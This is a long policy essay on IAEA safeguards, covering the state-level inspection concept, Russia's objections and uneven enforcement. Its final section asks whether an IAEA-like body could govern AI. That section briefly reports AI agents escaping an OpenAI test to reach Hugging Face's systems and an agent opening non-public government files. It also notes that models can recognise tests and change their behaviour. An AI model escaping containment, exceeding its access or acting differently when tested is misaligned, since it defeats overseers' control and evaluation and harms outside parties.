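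In 1982 the US delegate proposed a similar principle, asking the UN General Assembly to state that any attack on a peaceful nuclear installation "in violation of the Charter" seriously threatened the Agency's work. The general wording would have avoided singling out Israel. It would also have let a government argue that its own attack was lawful self-defence, as Israel and the United States did in 2025, or that the site was not peaceful.

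Existing law has similar gaps. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions restricts attacks on nuclear power stations but not on research reactors or enrichment plants. Israel, Iran and the United States have not ratified it.

India and Pakistan signed a narrower agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They exchange lists of these sites every January, even when relations have been very poor. Each has sites that the other could hit, so both have a reason to keep the agreement. A ban passed by the General Conference would not create this mutual restraint, and it would need an enforcement power that the Conference does not have.

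## Why did Russia oppose the state-level concept?

At the Board meeting of June 2012, Russia attacked the state-level concept, under which inspectors plan their work for a state as a whole instead of facility by facility. It accused the Agency's staff of making inspection policy in private. The attack surprised many of those present because the Secretariat had used the term since 2004.

### What the old rules missed

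From the late 1980s, inspectors followed the Safeguards Criteria, which fixed how often they visited each type of plant and how much they checked. Inspectors aimed to detect a sudden diversion within a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The rules were based on the assumption that any state might know how to turn diverted material into a bomb.

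How much inspection a country received therefore depended almost entirely on what it had declared. Inspectors spent a large share of their time in Japan, Germany and Canada, which had many reactors or fuel plants, and none at Iraq's hidden plants. Rockwood, who worked on safeguards law at the Agency until 2013, recalls in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that Hans Blix compared this to looking for a lost key under a street lamp because the light was better there.

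The Agency's workload was also growing without a matching increase in resources. In the five years to 2014, the quantity of nuclear material under safeguards rose by 14 per cent, and the Agency took on 136 more facilities and other locations.

In 2001, the Agency began to economise by reducing routine inspections, starting with Australia. The reductions applied to states that had an Additional Protocol and had earned the "broader conclusion", meaning that inspectors had found no sign of diversion or undeclared nuclear work. According to *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (Mayhew, 2021), a state usually needs four to ten years to earn this conclusion and can lose it, as Libya did for 2019. Rockwood explains that once inspectors were satisfied that a country had no hidden reprocessing, they could visit a power reactor once a year instead of four times.

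### How inspectors plan for a whole state

The method starts with the same three goals for every state with a comprehensive agreement. Inspectors try to detect diversion of declared material, secret production at declared plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else.

Agency staff then identify every technically plausible way the state could obtain material for a bomb. They are not supposed to guess whether it wants one. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives the example of a country with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. The country could divert uranium from the plant, shape it into targets in a hidden workshop, irradiate them in the reactor to make plutonium, and separate the plutonium at a second hidden site.

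Staff turn each step into a "technical objective", such as detecting the workshop. They give priority to steps that the state could easily carry out, that involve material close to bomb grade, or that several routes share. Where possible, they identify more than one way to meet each objective to compare costs.

Six "state-specific factors" influence the plan:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the Agency's latest conclusion about the state
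- the state's nuclear industry and related technical capabilities
- the quality of its own nuclear accounting
- whether particular methods, such as remote monitoring, will work there
- its co-operation with inspectors
- the Agency's past experience in the country

Some of this is mundane. Co-operation includes issuing visas promptly, and experience includes how often power cuts interrupt the cameras.

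The result is a document called a state-level approach, which the Agency carries out through a yearly plan. At the end of the year, staff compare the inspection results with everything else they know, follow up on inconsistencies and draw a conclusion about the state. The Agency consults the state's government about work on its territory, but Mayhew notes that the Agency does not show the government the document.

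The yearly plan depends most on whether the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion for a state. If it has, staff can choose some objectives each year and leave others for later, according to the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013). Otherwise, the plan must cover every objective on every plausible route, and the old Criteria still largely determine visits to declared plants.

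### Two countries with the same fuel

Norland and Sudland are two invented countries that both have an Additional Protocol and the broader conclusion. Each runs two power reactors on imported fuel and stores used fuel containing 4 tonnes of plutonium, or 500 significant quantities. Norland has no other nuclear industry, but Sudland also has a research institute with hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material), where chemists have studied plutonium separation, and a firm that could make centrifuge parts.

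Under the old Criteria, the three-month goal for used fuel would mean four inspections a year at each reactor in both countries. A state-level plan might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | Norland | Sudland |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor inspections under the Criteria | 8 | 8 |
| Most plausible routes | Used fuel, then a reprocessing plant built from nothing | Used fuel, then the existing hot cells; or secret centrifuges |
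| Reactor inspections under the new plan | 2 | 4, some unannounced |
| Visits to other places | 1 | 5, with swabs at the institute and the firm |
| Total under the new plan | 3 | 9 |

The two countries together receive 12 visits instead of 16, half of them to places where someone might process material secretly. But Sudland gets three times as many visits as Norland, although both have the same declared material and have followed every rule. Someone at the IAEA also had to decide how much the chemists' research counted as a capability.

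### Russia's three objections

Hibbs (2012) reported in *Russia's Safeguards Problem* that people at the June 2012 meeting described a state of shock, and that some diplomats still could not follow the details of the dispute five months later. Russia set out its case most fully at a conference in Vienna in October 2014.

Russia's main objection was that the concept relied too much on judgement. *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov* (2014) argued that the old rules were hard to politicise because plants of the same type got the same inspection whatever the country's allegiances. It warned that tailor-made plans could be used to pressure some governments and reward others for loyalty. Berdennikov called two of the six factors, co-operation and past experience, subjective, and said that almost anything could count as a "related" technical capability.

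Russia also objected to the use of intelligence from other governments. Berdennikov accepted that the Secretariat could use all relevant information, but warned that intelligence services might turn the safeguards department "into their branch". He wanted the Secretariat to disclose the origin of any information it had not collected itself and defend that information in open discussion at the Board.

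This would have given accused states a fairer chance to reply, but few governments would share intelligence on those terms.

Russia's third objection was that the Board had never approved the concept. The Secretariat answered that it needed approval only for new legal powers, and pointed out that the Board had "taken note" of an earlier version in 2002. Mayhew says that phrase usually amounts to approval, while Rockwood calls it a neutral acknowledgment. Russia therefore had a reasonable point about procedure, though Hibbs thought it was alone in insisting that the Board decide.

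Other governments shared some of the concerns. The critics included Argentina, Brazil and Iran, none of which was applying an Additional Protocol. Some states feared that the concept would be used to gain access that they had to grant only if they chose to adopt the protocol. A few argued that inspectors had no authority to look for undeclared material at all in states without a protocol. Rockwood considered this argument the real danger, because accepting it would have returned inspections to where they stood before 1991. Berdennikov accepted that inspectors could assess signs of secret work in such states, but wanted them to take unresolved suspicions to the Board.

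The United States, Canada, Australia and the European Union defended the concept.

### Two reports and a resolution

The Secretariat caused some of its own difficulties. According to Mayhew, it used several overlapping names for the practice, and a 2010 speech by Herman Nackaerts, then head of safeguards, made it sound new. In September 2012 the General Conference asked for an explanation. Amano's 11-page report of August 2013 met a hostile reception. Senior officials also contradicted one another about whether the concept differed from the existing "integrated safeguards".

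Tero Varjoranta, who took over as head of safeguards that October, spent much of the next year answering governments' questions. The Secretariat held six technical meetings and produced a second report of more than 60 pages in August 2014. It promised that:

- the concept would create no new rights or duties for states or inspectors
- it would not replace the Additional Protocol
- the list of six factors was complete and excluded politics
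- the analysis of routes would cover nuclear material, not weapon design
- inspection work would not move from one group of states to another

The last promise is hard to reconcile with the aim of concentrating resources where they matter most.

The IAEA also stressed how little it relied on outside tips. States' accounting reports gave it about 700,000 entries a year, and third parties supplied only a very small part of the information it received. But this is weak reassurance, because a single tip can open a case that lasts for years.

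In September 2014 the General Conference adopted a resolution on the state-level concept by consensus. According to Berdennikov, it required the Secretariat to consult each state closely on its plan and to get the state's agreement on practical arrangements for any new measures in the field. It also required the Secretariat to keep the Board informed and to start by updating the plans of the 53 states that already had them. Berdennikov welcomed this as a serious improvement and called the second report a good basis for further work, but he repeated his objections about intelligence and subjective factors.

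### Why did Russia object when it did?

The state-level concept posed little risk to Russia itself, because IAEA inspectors see only the civilian plants Russia offers them. Hibbs heard that Russia did not mind the IAEA applying the concept in the nuclear-weapon states.

Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, thought Russia had asked good questions that the Agency needed to answer. But legal principle alone does not explain Russia's campaign. Russia had supported the earlier reforms, and it objected to the state-level concept only eight years after the term first appeared. It had also given the Agency information about other countries, including, in the early 1990s, details of South Africa's weapons work and, in 2002, evidence against American claims about Iraq. This suggests that Russia worried less about the Agency using intelligence than about which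 governments would supply most of it.

Russia may have wanted to protect its partners. It had built Iran's power reactor at Bushehr and was backing Syria, and both countries would have benefited from limits on the IAEA's use of outside information. The theory is weak if it means protecting Russia's commercial customers, because the states already receiving lighter inspections under the concept included Armenia, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Slovakia and Ukraine, which all ran Soviet-designed reactors.

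Distrust over Syria and Iran better fits the timing of Russia's opposition. The Board's finding against Syria in June 2011 rested largely on American intelligence, and Amano's account of Iran's suspected weapons work followed that November. Russia attacked the concept seven months later. Hibbs reported a concern, understandable after Iraq, that such findings could help justify American military action. But Russia voted for the Board's resolution on Iran in November 2011, so it did not reject every conclusion that drew on foreign intelligence.

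Most of the people Hibbs questioned in 2012 saw the dispute as part of Russia's wider quarrel with the West, which included missile defence and Libya. Many of the concept's senior designers had worked for American government laboratories or agencies, which fed a Russian feeling that the West had pushed Moscow aside after the Cold War. Hibbs also cited a July 2012 speech in which President Vladimir Putin told his ambassadors to defend Russian interests more vigorously. The speech may help explain why Russia persisted, but Russia had begun attacking the concept a month earlier.

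Russia most likely opposed the state-level concept because the Syrian and Iranian cases made it suspicious of a practice it had found tolerable, and because bad relations with the West made it less willing to accept the Secretariat's answers. Whatever Russia's motives, its arguments about the Secretariat's discretion deserved a reply.

### Is the concept fairer?

The old rules were equal only in the narrow sense that similar reactors got similar inspections. They placed a heavy burden on countries with large, open nuclear industries and did little to find hidden ones. Giving Sudland more attention than Norland is a sensible way to correct this, as long as the reason is Sudland's laboratories and not its foreign policy.

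But bias would now be harder to detect. Under the Criteria, a government could compare how its reactor and its neighbour's were treated. Today Sudland cannot read Norland's plan, or even its own. Teams of specialists write the plans and committees review them for consistency, but they all work inside the Secretariat. Russia wanted to give the Board more control, which would have moved judgements from technical staff to 35 governments with allies to protect.

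The list of 53 states that had plans in 2014 is some evidence against the charge of rewarding loyalty. It included American allies such as Japan, Germany and South Korea, but also Cuba and Ecuador, the only two governments that had voted against the November 2011 resolution on Iran. But the list shows only which states qualified for lighter inspection, not whether the Agency treated similar states among them alike. Outside experts could test that by comparing the plans in confidence, since publishing them would reveal to a potential cheat which routes inspectors were not watching that year.

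### The concept since 2014

The Agency finished updating the 53 existing plans in 2016 and added 11 more that year. In 2017 it added 62, including 28 for states without an Additional Protocol. Mayhew reports that by the end of 2019 it had plans for 131 states, which held 97 per cent of the safeguarded material (measured in significant quantities) in countries with comprehensive agreements. The total may be somewhat higher now.

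Hibbs (2020) wrote that American and Russian views on nuclear verification had been diverging for about a decade. Russia does not appear to have announced a new position on the state-level concept in 2025 or 2026, and has concentrated on individual cases. In September 2026 it joined Iran and China in complaining that Iran's referral had politicised a technical matter. This time Russia was objecting to a decision by the Board, which it had wanted to put in charge of the concept in 2012.

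## How far does power explain uneven enforcement?

Russia, Iran and the Arab states accuse the Agency or its members of bias, but they make two kinds of complaint. The first is that the rules themselves are unequal. India, Israel, Pakistan and the five nuclear-weapon states would face less inspection than Iran even if the Board applied every agreement as written.

The second complaint is that the Board applies the same rule unequally. Romania and South Korea both had comprehensive agreements, and both had secretly worked with less than a gram of plutonium. The Board reported Romania to the Security Council but not South Korea.

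Power may explain unequal rules as well as unequal enforcement. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the treaty that exempts them, and American lobbying won India its trade exemption. Reading the agreements is enough to establish that the rules are unequal, but showing that the Board applies them unequally requires comparing similar cases and ruling out other reasons for any difference in treatment.

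### Five possible reasons

| Explanation | What it predicts | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance with a great power | Partners avoid a finding | South Korea and Egypt | North Korea and Syria, despite Chinese or Russian votes |
| Severity | Only breaches that matter for weapons lead to a finding | Iraq, Libya, Iran | Romania, with 0.1 grams of plutonium |
| Co-operation | States that confess and correct their breaches avoid a finding | South Korea and Egypt | Romania and Libya, though the Board reported them for information only |
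| Legal obligation | Only states with comprehensive agreements face a finding | All six states found in breach; India, Israel and Pakistan | Romania and South Korea, which had the same duty |
| Quality of evidence | Clear evidence brings a quick finding with wide support | Iraq | Iran, where the Board waited 22 months after learning the main facts |

Legal obligation has the best record. It explains why some states never face a finding, but it cannot separate one treaty member from another.

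Among treaty members, the case for favouritism rests on very few decisions. The Board has considered breaches by eight states and declined to make a finding against two, South Korea and Egypt, both of which were American partners. A random choice of two from the eight would produce that pair one time in 28, but the two states had other things in common that could also explain the Board's decisions. Both had worked with small quantities of nuclear material and eventually helped the inspectors, and their cases came up within four months of each other, while the Board was holding off on a finding against Iran.

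Romania's case is the closest to a fair test, because Romania had also co-operated and the quantity of material was also tiny, but it was not an American ally. However, its new government wanted to expose the old one, so it had little reason to resist a report. A better test would be an American ally that had hidden a large programme and obstructed inspectors, but the Board has never had to judge such a case.

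The protection a permanent member can offer is easier to see after the Board refers a case to the Security Council. The Council imposed no sanctions on North Korea in 1993, for example, or on Syria in 2011.

### What happens to states that seek the bomb

Researchers can compare more cases statistically if they look beyond the Board. Kaplow (2015), in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, examined how governments responded to countries that had or sought nuclear weapons. He paired each of these countries with every government that might punish it, for each year from 1957 to 2001, which gave about 30,000 observations. He asked whether the government had threatened or imposed sanctions on strategic materials, or had considered or carried out an attack on nuclear facilities.

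Such responses were rare. Governments imposed or threatened sanctions in about 0.6 per cent of the observations, and considered or launched attacks in about 0.1 per cent. Kaplow estimated eight statistical models, which also accounted for the two countries' relative power, their distance from each other and any conflict between them.

Political closeness mattered in all eight models. A government was less likely to punish a country that tended to vote with it at the UN. Formal alliances had a weaker effect. An alliance with any nuclear-armed state clearly reduced the risk in only two of the models, one for sanctions, where it cut the odds by about 40 per cent, and one for attacks.

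The likelihood of sanctions also depended on the severity of the case and the state's legal commitments. Each additional year of a weapons programme raised the odds of sanctions by 15 to 19 per cent. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty faced odds four to eight times higher than non-members, which fits the idea that governments more readily punish states that break a commitment than states that refuse to make one.

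Kaplow's own theory concerns a country's record across nuclear agreements. He scored countries on 22 of them and found that those with stronger records faced less punishment when they sought weapons. Among pairs of countries with a real risk of sanctions, moving from a fairly weak record to a fairly strong one lowered that risk by about nine percentage points. He suggests that other governments see a country with a strong record as less threatening and easier to persuade. A government could therefore treat two violators differently because their records differ, without favouring its friends.

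These results support part of the charge of bias, since friendship affected punishment even after Kaplow accounted for the age of the programme and treaty membership. But they describe what governments did on their own, and the Board might behave differently. The data also stop in 2001, before the cases of Libya, South Korea, Egypt, Iran and Syria reached the Board.

### A model of selective bargains

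Unequal treatment can also arise when great powers have no favourites. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) shows this with a model in which the nuclear powers act as a single player that wants other countries to give up nuclear weapons. The other players are pairs of rivals, such as Argentina and Brazil.

Suppose that having the bomb when its rival does not is worth 10 to a country, that facing a nuclear-armed rival without one costs it 10, and that building the bomb costs 4. With these invented numbers, the country's pay-offs are:

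| | Rival gives up the bomb | Rival builds it |
|---|---|---|
| Country gives up the bomb | 0 | −10 |
| Country builds it | 6 | −4 |

The country and its rival face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and end up with −4, although both would prefer 0.

The nuclear powers can change the outcome in three steps:

1. They threaten any country that stays outside the treaty with a sanction that costs it 2. Building outside the treaty now yields 4 or −6, depending on the rival.
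2. They offer members a reward, such as nuclear technology or a defence guarantee. A reward worth 4 raises the pay-off for giving up the bomb to 4 or −6, so joining is as good as staying out.
3. They threaten to punish members that cheat. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, and a cheat keeps the reward unless caught, the penalty must be 8 for cheating to be no better than complying.

Verdier assumes that a country with nothing to gain by refusing or cheating will join and comply. In general, the reward must equal the value of the bomb minus both the cost of building it and the sanction for staying out. Better inspection allows a milder penalty for cheating. If inspectors caught three-quarters of cheats, a penalty of 4 would be enough.

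Rivalries differ in intensity, so some countries need a larger reward than others to forgo the bomb. A single treaty is easier to negotiate than separate deals, but it gives everyone the same terms. If three countries need rewards of 1, 2 and 3, a uniform treaty must give each of them 3, or 9 in total, while separate deals would require 6 in rewards plus three negotiations. The most efficient solution is a modest treaty for countries with little reason to want the bomb, additional deals for those with more reason, and sanctions for the few that would need too large a reward.

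Verdier checked part of this against the dates when about 150 countries ratified the treaty. In any given year, a country in a long-running rivalry was 41 per cent less likely to ratify than a similar country without one. An American or Soviet defence guarantee made ratification 71 per cent more likely, except among members of the Rio Pact, an alliance of the United States and Latin American countries. Great powers therefore influenced which countries accepted full safeguards in the first place.

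The model explains much less about uneven enforcement. Every member complies in Verdier's solution, so there are no breaches for the nuclear powers to overlook. The model also treats those powers as one player, which leaves out the possibility of Russia or China protecting a country the United States wants to punish.

### Enforcement needs great powers

Defenders of the system reply that there would be little enforcement without the great powers' self-interest. The Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union created the Agency together in the 1950s, soon after both began sharing nuclear technology with their allies.

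Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman developed this argument in a 2015 model of superpower "collusion". *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017) discusses their work. In the model, most countries give up nuclear weapons willingly because they prefer a world in which few have them. A few countries want the bomb anyway, and the superpowers have to coerce them, which is feasible only because there are so few. The superpowers also have to act together, since each fears that the other will gain an advantage by letting its own clients arm.

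Alliances can strengthen enforcement. When South Korea arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction in South Korea, and promised to keep its troops there. Verdier reports that the sale fell through and that something similar happened in Taiwan. The alliance that may have helped South Korea before the Board in 2004 had earlier given Washington the means to stop South Korea's weapons programme. A count of Board findings does not include this kind of pressure.

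Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who reviewed Coe and Vaynman's article for the same forum, objects that both superpowers sometimes ignored a client's nuclear work when they had more urgent concerns. The Soviet Union had pressed for the treaty mainly to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. When India tested a device in 1974, Moscow did not criticise it, partly because India was a useful counterweight to China. The United States tried to stop Israel, Pakistan and South Africa from building weapons, then settled for asking these countries not to test their weapons or announce that they had them. Macdonald accepts that Washington did more in these cases than critics often assume, but still suspects that it would have gone further against less valuable partners.

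If enforcement depends on co-operation between great powers, it should weaken when their relations worsen. In *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, Petrovics (2026) thinks this is now happening as the United States, China and Russia compete. Bell (2023) argues that the United States is also losing the advantages that made its policy effective and will have to "pay more" for future deals. The Council's paralysis over Iran in 2026 fits both accounts.

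Verdier found an earlier sign of the same problem. Between 1977 and 1991, when the exporting countries had stopped co-ordinating their controls, countries ratified the treaty at about half the rate of the years before and after. He blames the exporters' disunity, but the end of the Cold War and of apartheid also helped bring countries into the treaty in the early 1990s, and his test cannot separate these causes.

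### What the record cannot show

The eight cases are a small sample, and they include only the breaches that came to light and reached the Board. The Secretariat settles other discrepancies in confidence, so outsiders cannot check whether it gives some governments more time or accepts weaker explanations from them.

Undiscovered breaches are a bigger problem. If four American allies and four American rivals cheated, and American intelligence helped expose three of the rivals but only one of the allies, an impartial Board would find against three rivals and one ally. Its record would look biased because of the information it had received.

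The real cases give some reason for this worry. American intelligence helped expose Iraq and Syria, but the Agency found the South Korean and Egyptian experiments itself. The United States probably would not have volunteered evidence against either partner.

The distribution of inspection effort is a partial test of whether the IAEA favored US allies. It does not suggest that they were treated leniently, since Japan, Germany and Canada received much of that effort under the old rules. Nobody outside the Agency can repeat the comparison for the newer state-level plans, because they are confidential.

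### Does selective enforcement drive states away?

Critics argue that selective enforcement eventually deprives the Agency of the co-operation it needs. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) warned that governments that shared the United States' fears about proliferation might refuse to follow its lead if it ignored their priorities, such as a ban on nuclear tests. In *Eroding Multilateral Architecture and Nuclear Non-proliferation Regime*, the Pakistani diplomats Ahmed and Khan call for non-discriminatory criteria for joining export-control groups, a change that would benefit Pakistan. Matchett (2018) describes a related case in Vienna, where resentment at the American-led nuclear security summits, which only 53 countries attended, politicised work that had been mostly technical.

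The best statistical evidence concerns weak enforcement. Kaplow (2014), in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, argues that each country finds compliance worthwhile only if enough others comply. For example, a government that needs at least eight in ten members to comply, and joined expecting nine, will comply until it learns that only seven do. Using data on violations of nuclear agreements, he found that a poor compliance record made further violations more likely.

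This does not show that unfairness has the same effect. Kaplow states that his argument is about whether others comply and does not depend on fairness. By his reasoning, punishing one of two cheating countries could be better than punishing neither, if it brought that country back into compliance.

Complaints of bias have not stopped countries from accepting inspection either. According to Kaplow's 2015 paper, the share of treaty members with a comprehensive agreement in force rose from 55 per cent in 1995 to 87 per cent in 2010. Those years included the invasion of Iraq, India's exemption and the decision not to report South Korea. Many of the newcomers had little or no nuclear material, however, so accepting an agreement was only a small burden for them.

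Some countries with larger nuclear programmes resist more strongly, and they object mainly to unequal rules. Egypt has long refused an Additional Protocol as long as Israel remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out further treaty restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament.

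## Would an IAEA-like body for AI apply its rules evenly?

Several AI executives have proposed copying parts of the IAEA to govern AI. A close copy would probably apply its rules less evenly than the IAEA does. The IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, but the most powerful AI systems come from private companies in the United States and China. Both countries can veto Security Council action against themselves.

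### Inspectors or a standards club?

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, made the best-known proposal in May 2023, calling for an equivalent of the IAEA for "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. The authority would inspect systems, conduct audits and track the use of computing power and electricity, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated the call in New Delhi in February 2026.

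OpenAI's proposals then became looser. In May 2026 Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said the company would support a US-led global body that included China, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In July Altman proposed a "US-led international forum" that would set standards, analyse risks and give the technology to nations and companies that follow the rules. He named the IAEA as one of his models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Two weeks later, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) described a US-led framework based on American legislation and "democratic values", without mentioning China.

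An agency set up by treaty has a legal right to send inspectors into member states and a procedure for deciding whether a state has broken the rules, while a forum publishes standards and leaves governments, companies or customers to apply them.

Altman's forum would also control access to technology, so it would resemble the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the group of exporting countries that made an exception for India, more than the IAEA's inspectorate. Governments that followed the rules would still depend on the supplier's government for access. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

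Governments have agreed to much less than inspection. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries also expected to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release.

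*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that China is building its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries had signed up to by the summer. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. The United Nations brought all 193 members together for a first dialogue on AI in July 2026 and plans a second for May 2027. The General Assembly was also due to hold an informal meeting on the subject on 15 December. Biometric Update notes that nobody has settled who would have the power to enforce any rules.

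The companies have not agreed on a plan either. In October Altman described three possible futures to his staff: an IAEA-like inspectorate, a joint organisation of leading laboratories, and one company far enough ahead to shut down its rivals. He seemed to prefer the inspectorate, according to Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"*, which relays a report in The Information. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but Inc. Russia reports that they disagree on key points. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia object that such rules would mainly protect the current market leaders. Their companies have commercial reasons to object, but there is a precedent for rules that favour those who write them, since the negotiators of the IAEA's Statute wrote a seating rule that favoured themselves.

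### Who would sit permanently?

An AI agency that copied Article VI of the IAEA Statute would give board seats to the ten members most advanced in AI, plus the leading member from any of the eight areas not represented among the ten.

In July 2026, a UN scientific panel published estimates of each country's share of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, which is one possible measure of advancement. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States had about 75 per cent and China about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries.

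The United States and China would be sure of seats. The other eight countries in the top ten would share at most 10 per cent of the computing power, so the country in tenth place could have no more than 1.25 per cent. The United States would have at least 60 times as much. Differences near the bottom of the list would be so small that one large data centre could move a country into or out of the top ten. The board would have to decide whether to count centres still under construction, and whether an American company's centre in another country counted for the United States or for the host.

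The rule about areas could add as many as six seats, because the United States and China would already represent North America and the Far East. The agency would therefore have between 10 and 16 designated members, some of which might have hardly any advanced AI of their own.

The share held by the United States and China depends on the measure used. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of the "cloud regions" where companies rent out GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. The two countries had 49 of these regions and all others had 52, which puts their share at just under half instead of 90 per cent. A region can contain many chips or few, so the count is a poor guide to who can train the largest models, but it is a reasonable guide to who can run them. Governments would have an incentive to argue for whichever measure put them in the top ten. The IAEA has never agreed how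 to measure "most advanced" in nuclear technology, which changes more slowly than AI.

Votes would be harder to distribute than seats. On a board of 35 with one vote each, the United States, with three-quarters of the computing power, would have less than 3 per cent of the votes. If the agency weighted votes by computing power, the United States could pass any resolution alone, even one that needed a two-thirds majority. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five international security agreements and concluded that an AI institution would have to balance global representation against the role of the leading powers, but they left the formula to future work.

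### An exemption would cover most of the risk

An AI treaty could copy the nuclear exemption by exempting countries whose companies had trained models above a certain size before a cut-off date. If it exempted the United States and China, inspectors would oversee only about a tenth of the computing power in the panel's estimate.

The main defence of the nuclear exemption, that inspection achieves little in a state that already has the bomb, does not apply well to AI. AI inspectors would look for dangers in the next model, which might be able to do things no earlier model could, and for accidents that affect other countries.

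Such accidents have already happened at the leading companies. In July 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test and reached the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a government health statistics portal. Biometric Update reports that a review found the agent had not reached sensitive personal data. If the treaty exempted the United States, Australia would have to accept inspection of its own data centres but could not ask inspectors to visit OpenAI.

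A voluntary-offer agreement would be more likely than a complete exemption. The United States could open its AI industry to inspectors except for activities with "direct national security significance", the same exception it uses for nuclear facilities. Power stations and warhead factories are usually separate places, so inspectors still have a useful list of civilian sites. But the same AI model can help an office worker write letters and an army find weaknesses in an enemy's computers. A government could therefore use the exception to withhold the models that inspectors most need to see.

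The US and Chinese governments have put little in writing, including on military AI. Bessent said in November that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government included this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", short for super intelligence, is Trump's preferred name for AI.) Inspectors could not check compliance with this promise without an agreed text.

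### The accused would hold the veto

The IAEA's Board has never found a permanent member of the Security Council in breach of a safeguards agreement. China and Russia have protected other countries in the Council, but under an AI treaty without exemptions, the United States and China would themselves be the most likely subjects of a complaint. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on proposals for a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions, so either country could veto sanctions against itself.

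Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, finds the same weakness in the control of chemical weapons. In 2021 members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended some of Syria's privileges, but tougher measures failed in the Security Council, where Syria had Russia's support. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. The organisation had not opened an official investigation by November of that year, when Wasil was writing. He still thinks an AI treaty would benefit from trusted inspectors, but does not expect them to replace the support of the major powers.

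In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rates the IAEA against six standards from political theory. He rates it as "strained" on non-domination, meaning the ability of the people and states affected by a decision to challenge, review and override it. His reasons are that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have nuclear weapons that other states must do without, and that those other states have little control over enforcement. He gives the same rating to the Agency's ability to correct violations, since a veto can block action and a state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty at 90 days' notice.

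Rost made the ratings alone and says another analyst might disagree with some of them. His rating of the IAEA's accountability as "strong" looks generous because it depends partly on Security Council sanctions, which have not been equally available against all states.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, warn that states with nuclear weapons or Security Council vetoes can shield themselves and their allies, and say that AI rules should prevent this. Their own plan would give universities, funders and research communities a veto over military uses of AI research. That might restrain a laboratory, but it would not remove a government's veto in the Security Council. The paper also says that nuclear violations led to mandatory referral and automatic consequences. This is contradicted by two cases: the Board did not refer South Korea to the Council, and the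 Council did not act on Syria.

### What could inspectors measure?

The IAEA is most independent when it has physical evidence, such as the swabs from North Korea. Inspectors could interpret the swabs without trusting American intelligence or knowing more about bombs than the North Koreans did.

Rost argues that nothing comparable exists for the capabilities of an AI model. Testers can show that a model can help with a cyberattack, for example, by getting it to do so. If they fail, the model may lack the ability, or they may have asked in the wrong way. Some models can also recognise a test and change their behaviour, and Rost cites a study in which models recognised tests with up to 80 per cent accuracy. An inspector can weigh plutonium without being a better chemist than the people who made it, but an AI system becomes harder to test as its abilities surpass those of its testers.

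Computing hardware is easier to inspect because large data centres occupy big buildings, use a lot of electricity and contain chips that inspectors can count. From the count, inspectors could tell how large a model a company could train, but not what it had trained or how safe the result was.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, went through 24 of the Agency's tools and looked for an AI version of each. She takes no position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI. She discusses three tools in detail:

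| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Krawec's view of feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources, updated twice a day and checked by analysts | Public database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports on trade and research beyond what agreements require | Companies publish incidents, audits and results of attempts to make their models misbehave | Medium, because companies would have to agree |
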